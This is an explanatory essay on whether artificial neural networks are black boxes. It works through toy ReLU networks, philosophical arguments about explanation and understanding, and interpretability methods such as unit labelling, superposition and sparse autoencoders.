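# Are artificial neural networks black boxes? What access to units and connections does and does not explain

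## The dispute and the concepts it turns on

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating parts, called units, that pass numbers to one another. Such networks recognise images, translate text and play games. Since the early 2010s neuroscientists have also used them as models of the brain. They train a network on a task that animals can do, such as recognising objects, and compare the activity inside it with recordings from living tissue. Critics object that this explains nothing because the network is itself a black box, meaning that nobody understands it either.

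In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) denied that artificial neural networks are black boxes. They called them "transparent boxes" because anyone who has the program can read every number in it. Looking inside a network would not settle the dispute, which combines two questions, whether we can look inside and whether we understand what we see there.

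### A network small enough to read

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function to produce its activation. Each weight belongs to a connection between two units and sets how strongly the first affects the second; a positive weight pushes the second unit's sum up and a negative one pushes it down. Many units also add a constant, the bias, before they apply the function. A common function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

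The names come from biology. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, compare an activation to the firing rate of an idealised neuron, but warn against equating units with real neurons, which are more complex in structure and in how they behave over time.

Here is a complete network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in the middle and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

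h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

All four weights from the inputs to the middle units are 1. Unit h2 has a bias of −1. The output unit has weights of 1 and −2 and applies no function to its sum. Units at the same stage of the calculation form a layer, and those between the input and output are called "hidden" only because of their position. A network with more than one hidden layer is "deep", so this one is shallow.

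Let each input be 0 (off) or 1 (on). There are four cases:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation of h2 is zero unless both are on, in which case the output unit subtracts 2 from the count. Without ReLU, y would be (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − (x1 + x2), and the four outputs would be 2, 1, 1 and 0 instead.

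A person chose these weights, but in practice training sets them. Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe the most common kind of training, in which the weights start as small random numbers and the program runs the network on examples with known right answers. A loss function measures how far the outputs fall from those answers. For every weight, the program computes how the loss would change if that weight changed a little (the derivative), then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing these derivatives efficiently.

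Suppose the small network's weight from h2 to the output is −1 and everything else is as above. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, and the right answer is 0. If training minimizes the squared error, which here is 1, the derivative with respect to this weight is 2 × (output − right answer) × h2 = 2. The derivative is positive, so the weight should go down. A training step that subtracts a tenth of the derivative changes the weight to −1.2, the output to 0.8 and the squared error to 0.64. In the other three cases h2 is zero, so they don't affect this weight, and further steps move it towards −2.

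The toy network has six weights and one nonzero bias. The networks in dispute have much the same parts in far greater numbers. ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network that Doerig and colleagues use as an example, has over 23 million parameters (weights and biases). AlexNet, the network that made the approach famous, has 60 million parameters in 8 layers.

### The charge

Doerig and colleagues cite two works at the sentence where they deny that networks are black boxes, and the two make quite different complaints.

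One is by Leek, Leonardis and Heinke, published in 2022 in a special issue of *Vision Research* on deep networks. According to Doerig and colleagues, the objection is that the models are too complicated to give a deeper understanding of cognition. Older models in psychology had a handful of parameters, each with a meaning. In a drift-diffusion model of quick decisions, for instance, one parameter is how fast evidence builds up and another is how much of it a person needs before answering. A network with millions of weights has no such small set of meaningful parameters, and critics ask what anyone gains by modelling one complex system with another. The worry is older than deep learning, and Doerig and colleagues trace it to a 1991 article by the psychologist Michael McCloskey.

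The other work is a famous 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. As Doerig and colleagues describe it, they object that networks do not compute with symbols and lack properly structured representations. Human thought seems to be systematic, in that a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because the same parts can fill either role. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks of simple units have this property, though they accepted that such a network could in principle implement a symbolic system. Their objection is about what kind of machine a network is, and someone could hold it while understanding every network perfectly, so only Leek and his co-authors object that networks are black boxes.

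The charge has since become a persistent worry in the philosophy of neuroscience. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner describe it as the fear that neuroscientists are "trading one black box for another", which they consider unfounded. Storrs and Kriegeskorte credit the neuroscientist Kendrick Kay with a related criticism, that a network may predict brain activity and behaviour very well without explaining either.

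The fullest recent version is *The Black Box Paradox* (2025), a review in the journal *Information*. It focuses on motor control, the study of how the nervous system produces movement. Its central example is a network that decodes intended movements from activity in the motor cortex with high accuracy. The accuracy score would be the same whether the network was picking up the brain's actual commands or depending on feedback from the moving limb, on preparatory activity that precedes a movement without specifying it, or on some regularity in the data with no biological significance.

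According to the review, this is a particular problem in motor control because researchers have not agreed on what the brain controls. In one theory, the brain sets the thresholds at which muscles become active; in another, it predicts the sensory results of its own commands. When an outside force pushes people's arms off course as they reach for a target, they gradually adapt. A network can closely fit the curve of that adaptation, but the fit doesn't show that the brain contains the predictive mechanism proposed in the second theory.

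*The Black Box Paradox* acknowledges that researchers can examine weights and activations, but argues that these are so numerous and interact in such complex ways that meaningful interpretation is extremely hard. It does not object to networks where people need only predictions, as in a device that turns brain signals into text.

Part of the disagreement comes from networks being used for different purposes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, insist on separating statistical tools from computational models. A movement decoder is a statistical tool for reading brain data. Doerig and colleagues mainly defend networks as models, which are supposed to do a task in something like the way the brain does. The 2025 review criticises both uses, so a defence of networks as models may not answer its criticism of decoders.

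### The reply

The reply takes up only a few lines in a long paper about the philosophy of science, and it contains four claims that can be true or false independently of one another:

1. The parts are accessible. Researchers have "easy access to each unit's activities and connections".
2. Experiments are much faster. An in-silico experiment, meaning one on a computer model instead of a living organism, runs orders of magnitude faster than an experiment on any biological brain.
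3. The experiments are "for now" free of the ethical concerns that come with classical experimentation.
4. Tools exist that make networks easier to interpret and that test them against biological data.

The claim about tools covers two kinds. Some tools compare a network with a brain. Representational similarity analysis, for example, tests whether the pictures that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain, and encoding models predict a neuron's response from a weighted sum of unit activations. Other tools examine the network by itself. Researchers can chart which inputs a unit responds to, or use ablation (removing a unit or connection, or fixing its value) to see what changes. Doerig and colleagues mention studies that cut a network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back or sideways, to learn what they contribute.

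Little of this was new in 2022. Barrett, Morcos and Macke had already pointed out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) that researchers can measure every unit in an artificial network at once, in response to any input. Researchers also have the complete set of weights, equivalent to a brain's full wiring diagram, and can make precise ablations. They can have a record of every stimulus the network has ever received and of the learning process that set its weights, which no animal experiment offers. Barrett et al. also recommended networks as model systems for rapidly developing and testing new methods of analysis.

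A year later Storrs and Kriegeskorte wrote that networks, unlike brains, "permit perfect access to the entire system". They noted that an experimenter can therefore stop and restart a network, retrain it in a different environment, damage any combination of its parts and put them back, and record from it without tiring or harming it. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte is also one of the 2022 paper's eleven authors, which may be how the idea got there, though the paper cites neither of these earlier reviews. The remark about ethics seems to be new in the 2022 paper.

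Both earlier reviews acknowledge that access to a network's units and connections leaves something unexplained. Barrett and colleagues list as a challenge for their field that "we do not yet fully understand the solutions" that networks learn, even though researchers have full experimental access and the units are simple. They take this as a warning to neuroscience that better instruments for recording from the brain will be necessary but not sufficient. Storrs and Kriegeskorte follow their discussion of perfect access with a section on "illuminating the black box", where they write that scientists will hardly be satisfied with a model until they can express more concisely how it works.

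They also describe a case where someone managed it. In 2017 Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The hard part is finding which points in the two images correspond to the same point in the world. They traced the sign and strength of the trained weights and found that the network worked mostly by suppressing wrong matches, rather than by looking for right ones as one might expect. They then condensed this strategy into a short mathematical model, which reproduced several previously unexplained oddities of human depth perception.

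### Two senses of "black box"

In the strict sense, a system is a black box to anyone who knows only its inputs and outputs. A commercial language model is a black box to customers who use it over the internet, but not to the company that stores its weights. Anyone with access, meaning the ability to read and change every weight and activation, is not dealing with a black box in this sense.

In the looser sense, a black box is a system whose inside we can see but don't understand. *The Black Box Paradox* uses the term this way, as does the section heading of Storrs and Kriegeskorte. Understanding a network here means having an account of what its parts do together that is shorter than the network itself and predicts how the network will behave on new inputs or after someone changes it. Philosophers disagree about what exactly understanding requires. Not everyone who accepts the looser label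 agrees with the critics' conclusion. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, a philosophical paper, reports the view of Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) that the individual parameters of a trained network are often uninterpretable but that networks still help us understand the brain.

Doerig and colleagues explicitly deny the strict charge. Their position on the looser one is less clear. They say that tools for interpretation exist, but also that no simple equation can replace a network of this kind and that "to know what the model predicts, one needs to run the model". They count this in favour of networks because they think the brain probably can't be replaced by a simple equation either.

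In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information, and an account of a network may address any of them. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. At the computational level, the small network detects whether exactly one input is on. At the algorithmic level, it adds up the inputs and then subtracts twice the amount by which the total exceeds 1. The implementation is, strictly, a computer chip, though neuroscientists who use networks as models usually treat units and weights as standing in for cells and synapses.

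Even in a network this small, a description at one level can cover inputs that a description at another level doesn't. When both inputs are 0.5, "exactly one input is on" doesn't determine the output, because neither input is properly on or off. We can still predict the output from the algorithmic description. The inputs total 1, with no excess over 1, so the output should be 1. Running the network confirms this, with h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1.

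## Does access amount to understanding? The philosophical arguments

Anyone who reads the weights of the small network can soon work out how it detects when exactly one input is on. Doing the same for a network with millions of weights is far harder. Some cognitive scientists think it is also unnecessary, because we already understand these networks.

### Knowing a network because we built it

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, put that view most bluntly. Their target is "mysterianism", a term from the philosophy of mind for the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They think it has no place in talk about machines. Reduced to steps, their argument is roughly this:

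1. We know the mechanism of a neural network, because we designed and built it.
2. We know what it is for.
3. We know the mathematical function we ask it to approximate, which maps inputs to target outputs.
4. Anyone who knows these things about an engineered system knows how it works.
5. So it is a mistake to call networks black boxes or to say that nobody knows how they work.

They expect the objection that networks often surprise the people who build them. They reply that pendulums and databases can also surprise their builders, yet experts understand them well enough. They also ask why someone who understands one unit should stop understanding when there are thousands. In their view, anything that remains unknown is the data a network has stored.

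No single ReLU unit can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, its output should be 0, so its bias b must be zero or negative. With one input on, the output should be 1, so each weight must be 1 − b. With both on, the unit then outputs 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, when it should output 0. A network's ability to detect this comes from the arrangement of several units. Doerig and colleagues favour models in which simple units together produce something that none of them shows alone, and they treat this as a defining feature of those models.

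The step from mechanism, purpose and target to "how it works" is weaker still. Here is another network for the same job:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Each middle unit checks whether one input exceeds the other, so we can call this the comparing network and the earlier one the counting network. Both give the right answer in all four cases. They also have the same purpose, the same target function and the same structure of two ReLU units feeding an output. But when each input is 0.5, the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0. Someone could know everything on Guest and colleagues' list and still not know which answer to expect, because the list covers the top and bottom of Marr's levels but leaves out the middle one, the algorithm. Knowing the data wouldn't help either, since the same four examples fit both networks.

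Guest and colleagues could answer that a network's mechanism includes its exact weights, which do settle the matter. In a network with two middle units, the answer is easy to see from the weights. But people design the architecture of a large network, and training finds the weights, so having built the network is a good reason to claim to know its architecture but a poor reason to claim to know what its weights do together. This gap matters in practice. A chess program that searches three moves ahead will miss a threat that takes four, and neither the rules of chess nor a wiring diagram of the processor reveals that weakness.

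A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is a fairer comparison. It swings chaotically even though physicists can write down its equations, so unpredictability alone doesn't prove ignorance. But physicists also know that small swings will be regular and large ones may not be, so they know roughly where their predictions will fail. People who use large networks often don't know even roughly where their predictions about the networks will fail.

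Guest and colleagues also charge that people have co-opted the word "understanding" to sell AI through mystification. That may well be true of some company announcements, but it can't be the whole story, because neuroscientists raised the same problem years before anyone sold chatbots built on these networks. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), Gao and Ganguli noted how complete researchers' access to a trained network is, much as Barrett and colleagues did three years later, and asked what it would mean to understand how such a network computes.

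One example is a linear network (one whose units apply no function to their sums) with 5,000 units, which can have 25 million connections. The connections followed such a simple pattern that the activity of all the units stayed within six dimensions, so six numbers give the state of the whole network at any moment. A statistical method can recover the number of dimensions, and the rules by which the state changes, from the network's spontaneous activity. This doesn't require the complete list of weights, and the list alone wouldn't have made the dimensions or the rules obvious.

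The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who quotes Gao and Ganguli, also denies that networks are black boxes in the strict sense. But she thinks that even a network's builders often don't understand how it arrives at a particular prediction.

Guest's group and Doerig's both reject the phrase "black box", but they have very different plans for networks. Doerig and colleagues hold that neuroscientists will best understand the brain's computations, representations and learning by modelling them in networks. Guest is much more wary of using networks this way. In *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examine how researchers infer claims about the mind from a network's success at a task, or from its resemblance to human behaviour or brain activity. This inference is logically invalid. If the brain worked like the network, the network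 would predict the brain, but it could also predict the brain for other reasons. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, they add that their field often fails to follow important lines of argument to the end.

Doerig and colleagues accept that systems built very differently from a brain can still predict what it does, and they conclude that researchers should test networks at more levels, from single neurons up to behaviour.

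### Explaining without understanding

A more careful kind of optimist separates explaining a network from understanding it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, were responding to a worry in medicine, that the most accurate AI systems are the most complex and therefore the least explainable, which would make them hard to trust. They reply that complexity leaves explainability untouched:

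1. Something counts as an explanation because of how the explaining statements are connected to the thing explained.
2. Adding complexity to those statements does not break the connection.
3. So adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable.

They call the conclusion the indefeasibility thesis and check it against four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. On the deductive-nomological account, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. On the inductive-statistical account, we explain it by showing that statistical laws make it probable. On the causal-mechanical account, we must cite the causal processes and interactions that led to it. On the new mechanist account, we must show how parts and their activities regularly bring it about.

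Their test case is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a clinic its choice of category matched the experts' 90% of the time. Suppose the network labels one image "dense". We can explain this deductively by listing every weight, every connection and the numbers that make up the image, and adding the rule that the network picks the most probable category. The label "dense" follows from these premises. We can explain statistically why the network is usually right by citing the training procedure and the training images.

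The argument is sound, at least for deduction. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from any longer set of laws that together entail that law. But the deductive explanation of the mammogram's classification amounts to running the network on paper. Someone who worked through it would arrive at "dense" without knowing what the network looks for in breast tissue, and would have to repeat the whole calculation for a slightly different image.

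Erasmus and colleagues wouldn't deny this. They hold that understanding requires both an explanation and something more, which other philosophers describe as an intelligible theory or a mental grasp. Complexity, in their view, can take away that second part. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better. An interpretation can cover all or part of the original explanation, it can address the network's behaviour in general or a single output, and it can be exact or approximate. For example, a decision tree (a chain of simple yes-or-no questions) that gives nearly the same answers as a network is an approximate interpretation of it.

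In 2022 the philosopher Yunus Prasetya objected that the four accounts leave out a fifth, on which complexity does matter. This is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account, which holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument used repeatedly. Newton's laws, for example, explain planets, projectiles and tides with the same few principles. The mammogram network, by contrast, has a huge number of weights as its "premises", and all that anyone can derive from them is how it will label pictures of breast tissue. Prasetya concluded that such networks are not explainable on Kitcher's account.

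Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a poor explanation is still an explanation. Kitcher himself treats explanations as deductive arguments, and a deduction from a million premises is as valid as one from three. They also argue that unification is a virtue of whole theories, so it should be assessed across research on networks in general, where they find a fair amount of it. The same training method works for many different networks, the design behind the mammogram network can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories, and researchers can approximate many networks with decision trees. They admit that AI may not yet have had a unifier like Newton or Darwin.

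The first answer preserves the thesis but makes it rather modest, because any list of true premises that entails the output now counts as an explanation, however long it is. The second addresses a different question, since a general theory of training may explain why networks get good at their tasks but not why this network called this mammogram dense. The two sides end up close to agreement. Erasmus and Brunet endorse Prasetya's suggestion to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, and nobody in the exchange thinks a list of weights is easy to understand.

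### The recipe instead of the weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think networks are much easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their connections or the inputs their units respond to. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture (which units exist and how they connect), the objective (what the loss function measures) and the learning rule (how the weights change). They conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be much simpler than the resulting brain.

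Doerig and colleagues, who include Konrad Kording, centre their programme on the same ingredients and add the statistics of the training data. Crook and Kästner agree that the designed parts of a network are not opaque. They also describe a study that shows what researchers can learn by varying those parts. In 2022 Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in working memory, some with a mechanism that temporarily changes the strength of connections and some without. Both kinds coped with distractions. The networks with the mechanism got worse more gradually when they lost connections, and their activity looked more like that of the prefrontal cortex in primates. The researchers therefore learned something about what the mechanism contributes without interpreting individual weights.

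The recipe doesn't specify which algorithm a particular trained network will use. For example, a recipe might consist of two inputs, two ReLU units, an output, the four examples and squared error as the loss. The counting network and the comparing network both fit that recipe with zero error, and which one training produces depends on the random starting weights. Anyone who knows those weights can repeat the training exactly, but that only means running the program again.

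Doerig and colleagues themselves give a good reason to doubt that knowing a short set of rules is enough to understand what the rules produce. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off depending on their neighbours, fit on half a post-it note, but there is no general shortcut for working out what a pattern will become after many steps. Doerig and colleagues think that learning in networks is the same, and that no existing mathematics can predict the trained network directly from the recipe that produced it. The recipe is therefore short enough to count as understanding, but it predicts too little. It predicts general trends, such as the effect of the memory mechanism, better than it predicts what one network will do on one input.

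How much we can hope to understand beyond the recipe may depend on the task. A handful of rules is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that has learned the game might have a similarly short description. Go players have no such short set of rules for playing well, and a network that beats them may not contain one either.

### Whether better prediction costs understanding

Chirimuuta argues, in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021), that if some networks are too complicated to grasp, neuroscience faces a trade-off between models that predict accurately and models that help us understand. Chirimuuta compares two methods of estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. The first, from 1986, uses a fairly simple formula. It rests on false assumptions, but scientists can see how it works and it is surprisingly useful.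 The second, a recurrent network from 2012, is more accurate, but nobody can understand it at a glance.

Crook and Kästner, who reject the trade-off, distinguish two obstacles to explaining a network. First, the explanation isn't *given*, because training sets the network's inner structure and scientists don't get an account of it just by building the model. Second, the explanation may not be *simple*, even if careful analysis can provide one. Chirimuuta thinks the second obstacle is enough for the trade-off, because an equation with so many terms wouldn't give anyone a feel for how changing one term affects the rest.

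Crook and Kästner grant that complex models are harder to understand. Their argument is about what the models are for:

1. Neuroscientists want to understand phenomena such as vision, and models are a means to that.
2. How easy a model is to understand is one thing, and how much it helps us understand the phenomenon is another.
3. A partial grasp of an accurate model can help more than a perfect grasp of an inaccurate one.
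4. So there is no trade-off in principle between predicting well and understanding.

Crook and Kästner support the claim about partial grasp with a made-up case in which five factors determine some behaviour. Bob's model has two predictors, which he adds in his head without error. Alice's model has five. She estimates a weighted sum of the first four, but she always forgets the fifth and sometimes muddles the numbers. Bob understands his model perfectly and Alice doesn't understand hers, but her predictions are better, so they conclude that she understands the behaviour better.

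Whether Alice's estimate is better than Bob's depends on what she leaves out. If every factor is 10 and she gets her sums right, Alice estimates 26 and Bob estimates 20. If the fifth factor, which she forgot, should have a weight of 0.1, the true value is 27 and Alice is closer. If it should have a weight of −3, the true value is −4 and Bob is closer. Crook and Kästner say that the forgotten factor stands for the parts of a network that remain opaque. With a real network, we usually don't know in advance whether those parts have a small effect, as with the weight of 0.1, or a large one, as with −3.

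This doesn't undermine their conclusion, because they claim only that nothing rules out gaining understanding from complex models, and they say that whether we actually gain it is an empirical question. As a proof of principle, they cite work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The team found that the more than 50,000 parameters involved in detecting curves carry out an algorithm that can be described in a few English sentences. The team then rebuilt that part of the network from scratch and compared it with the original. This work overcame both obstacles, though only for one part of one network.

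According to Crook and Kästner, a person grasps a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it in detail, and intervene on it or at least describe how one would. All three abilities come in degrees, and we can ask to what degree someone has each of them for a given neural network.

### Asking a narrower question

Much of this disagreement comes from using the same words for different questions. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, David Colaço and eight co-authors offer five guidelines for avoiding this, without taking a side on the question in their title.

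They ask people to define "explanation" first, because people can agree about a network and still disagree about what an explanation is, as Prasetya and his opponents did in the mammogram exchange. People should also specify what they want explained. A network might explain how we recognise objects and have no bearing on colour vision, so an objection about one needn't matter for the other.

Another guideline is to judge a model by the features its makers attribute to the brain. Nobody thinks that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons, so a difference in these numbers is no objection. But many researchers do claim that successive layers correspond to successive visual areas, so evidence against that would be an objection.

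Colaço and his co-authors also note that a single model is rarely a complete explanation. To explain the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron, scientists combine models of ion channels, equations for the voltage across the cell membrane, and several other models. It makes more sense to ask how much explanatory information a network contains than whether or not it explains a phenomenon.

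The last guideline is about intelligibility, meaning how well people can understand a model. Critics should say whether they find the network itself or its relation to the brain hard to understand, who has to understand it, and how well. Colaço and his co-authors point out that people who train networks professionally find them less mysterious than outsiders do, and that ideas that baffled one generation have often become basic science for the next.

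Familiarity can be mistaken for understanding. An engineer who has trained hundreds of networks may feel familiar with them but still be unable to predict what a particular network will do if someone deletes a unit. So if understanding comes in degrees, we need a test for each degree that a person could fail.

### What "we understand it" can mean

Here are six things people may mean when they say they understand a network, each with a test and an example from the counting network.

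1. *We can run it.* Given an input, we can produce the output by doing the sums. This takes nothing more than access. We put in 1 and 1 and get 0.
2. *We know the recipe.* We can state the architecture, objective, learning rule and training data, and say roughly how the results would differ if we changed one of them. For the counting network the recipe is two ReLU units, the squared error and four examples.
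3. *We can describe a part.* We can say which inputs make a unit or a group of units active. Given inputs that are either off or on, h2 is active only when both are on.
4. *We can predict new cases.* We can say what the network will do with an input nobody has tried, using an account shorter than the network. The earlier prediction for inputs of 0.5 is an example.
5. *We can predict the effect of a change.* Before anyone removes or alters a part, we can say what will happen. Without h2 the network just counts, so its outputs in the four cases will be 0, 1, 1 and 2.
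6. *We can write the algorithm by hand.* From our description alone, someone who has never seen the weights could build a replacement that behaves like the original, including on new inputs and after matching changes to its parts. "Add up the inputs, then subtract twice any excess over 1" is such a description.

The order is only approximate. Someone who downloads a trained network may be able to describe many of its units without knowing the recipe, while the makers, who may know the recipe, may not be able to describe any. If running networks and knowing most of the recipe is enough for understanding, Guest and colleagues are right that we understand them. The deductive explanation of the mammogram provides no more understanding than running the network does. Understanding in the stricter sense begins when a short account also predicts what the network will do in new cases.

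Describing a part is not enough for that, because the description leaves out how the rest of the network uses the part's output. If we know only that h2 is active when both inputs are on, we might guess that it raises the network's output, but the output unit subtracts h2's activation.

Writing the algorithm by hand is the most demanding, and we can easily believe we have done it when we haven't. Suppose someone studied the counting network and wrote down "take the difference between the inputs and ignore the sign". A replacement built from that description would be the comparing network, and it would pass all four cases. Setting both inputs to 0.5 would reveal the mistake, and so would removing a unit. Without h2, the comparing network gives 0, 0, 1 and 0, a pattern that no single deletion in the counting network's middle layer produces.

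## Observation: what single units respond to

Researchers trying to understand a trained network usually begin by finding out what makes single units active. This describes only part of the network, but it requires little more than access to the units, and programs can now do it for huge numbers of them. It also led to a public argument about black boxes in 2026.

### How to read a unit

The usual procedure has five steps:

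1. Run the network on a large collection of inputs and record the unit's activation each time.
2. Sort the inputs by activation. Look at the ones at the top, then at a sample from further down.
3. Synthesise an input that excites the unit. For an image network, a program starts with random noise, computes how the activation would change if each pixel changed a little, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. This is backpropagation again, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. For a language model, another language model can write passages and keep the ones that work.
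4. Propose a label, such as "curves that open to the left".
5. Score the label on new inputs. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, sees only the label and predicts when the unit will be active, or how strongly.

Looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can lead to the wrong label. In the counting network, h2 measures how far the total of its two inputs exceeds 1. If each input can be anything from 0 to 1, its strongest activation comes when both are fully on, which suggests the label "both inputs are on". We would only find the right label by looking at weaker activations: inputs of 1 and 0.2 give an activation of 0.2, while 0.5 and 0.5 give none. A synthesised input wouldn't correct the mistake. Starting from 0.6 and 0.6, the program would raise both inputs equally, perhaps to 2 and 2, which would seem to confirm the wrong label.

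Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of their units can have large positive or large negative activations. Each of these units computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, the gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). It is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. With g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is about 11.8. With g = 4 and u = −3, it is about −11.8, and with g = −4 and u = 3, it is only about −0.2. A unit's positive and negative activations can occur on quite different texts, so researchers often label the two signs, which they call the unit's poles, separately.

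### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 4e:55 in the image network InceptionV1 is a well-known example of a polysemantic unit, meaning one that responds to unrelated things. It responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat faces or car fronts" might score well as a description, but it is a poor guide to unfamiliar images because it doesn't help predict what else the unit might respond to.

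The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by having unrelated features share units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in one unit or in a pattern across many.

Four units can store six features this way, because there are six ways to choose a pair of units from four. Suppose a cat face switches on units 1 and 2, a car front switches on units 1 and 3, and a violin switches on units 1 and 4, with three more features on the remaining pairs. Unit 1 then responds to cat faces, car fronts and violins. A later unit can still detect cat faces by computing ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1), where a1 and a2 are the activations of units 1 and 2. This gives 1 for a cat face alone and 0 for any other single feature. But if a cat face appears together with the feature stored on units 3 and 4, all four units switch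 on, and the detectors for all six features give 1 even though only two are present.

A network can pack in more features than it has units only if those features rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a network with 30 units to represent 400 features. When the features were common, the network used one unit for each of 30 features and failed on the rest. It represented more than 30 when the features were rare enough.

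If a real network does this, its features should still be there as patterns over several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for those patterns. It takes the first network's activations, computes a long list of feature values from them, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. The list is usually much longer than the number of units, but training pushes most of its values to zero for any given input. The loss is

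loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature values),

where the reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Some versions instead fix the number of features that can be active at once.

The penalty is necessary because perfect reconstruction is easy. For the four units above, the autoencoder could copy each unit into its own feature, and a cat would then make two features active. The autoencoder could also learn six features, one for each pair of units, and rebuild the activations just as well with only one feature active for a cat. The penalty favours the six features, which in this case are the ones the network stores. People then label the learned features in the same five steps they use for units.

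In a large network, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations leaves things out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when researchers replaced the activations at one point in a language model with such a reconstruction, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Someone who studies the autoencoder's features is therefore studying an approximation of the network.

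Early counts found few readable units in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the units of a small one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median unit got 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to label units in another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure. Both figures appear in an essay by Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and has since changed his mind about what they mean.

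### The case for "already clean"

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which helped make the cat and car unit famous. In October 2026, while working at the AI startup Goodfire, he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it, he argues that he and others misread the early evidence, and that researchers can study most units without first untangling them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

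On the new reading, unit 4e:55 detects a V shape. Gao (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, says that the unit is excited by pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat, and suppressed by round faces, balls and wheels. The older synthesised images were misleading because the program used any short cut that raised the activation, and the training pictures contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images. Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it.

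"V shape" is a better kind of label than "cat faces or car fronts" because it predicts that the unit will also respond to Vs in images without cats or cars, as it does with the flames and fireboats. These examples are striking, but they don't measure how well the label fits, and V shapes are common in photographs. A fairer test would give a judge both labels and the same random sample of images.

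*Zoom In* also described a car detector that seemed to feed into a set of dog units, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says this was the original example of superposition. He now says that no later unit uses that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right form. According to Gao, the supposed dog units detect whether something faces the camera and has matching sides, which helps recognise cars as well as dogs.

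Almost every unit in the rest of InceptionV1's deep layers looked like a mixture. Cammarata blames the architecture, along with weak tools. He retrained the network with existing improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader units. For example, a small network had a single car unit, while a larger one had many units for particular kinds of car.

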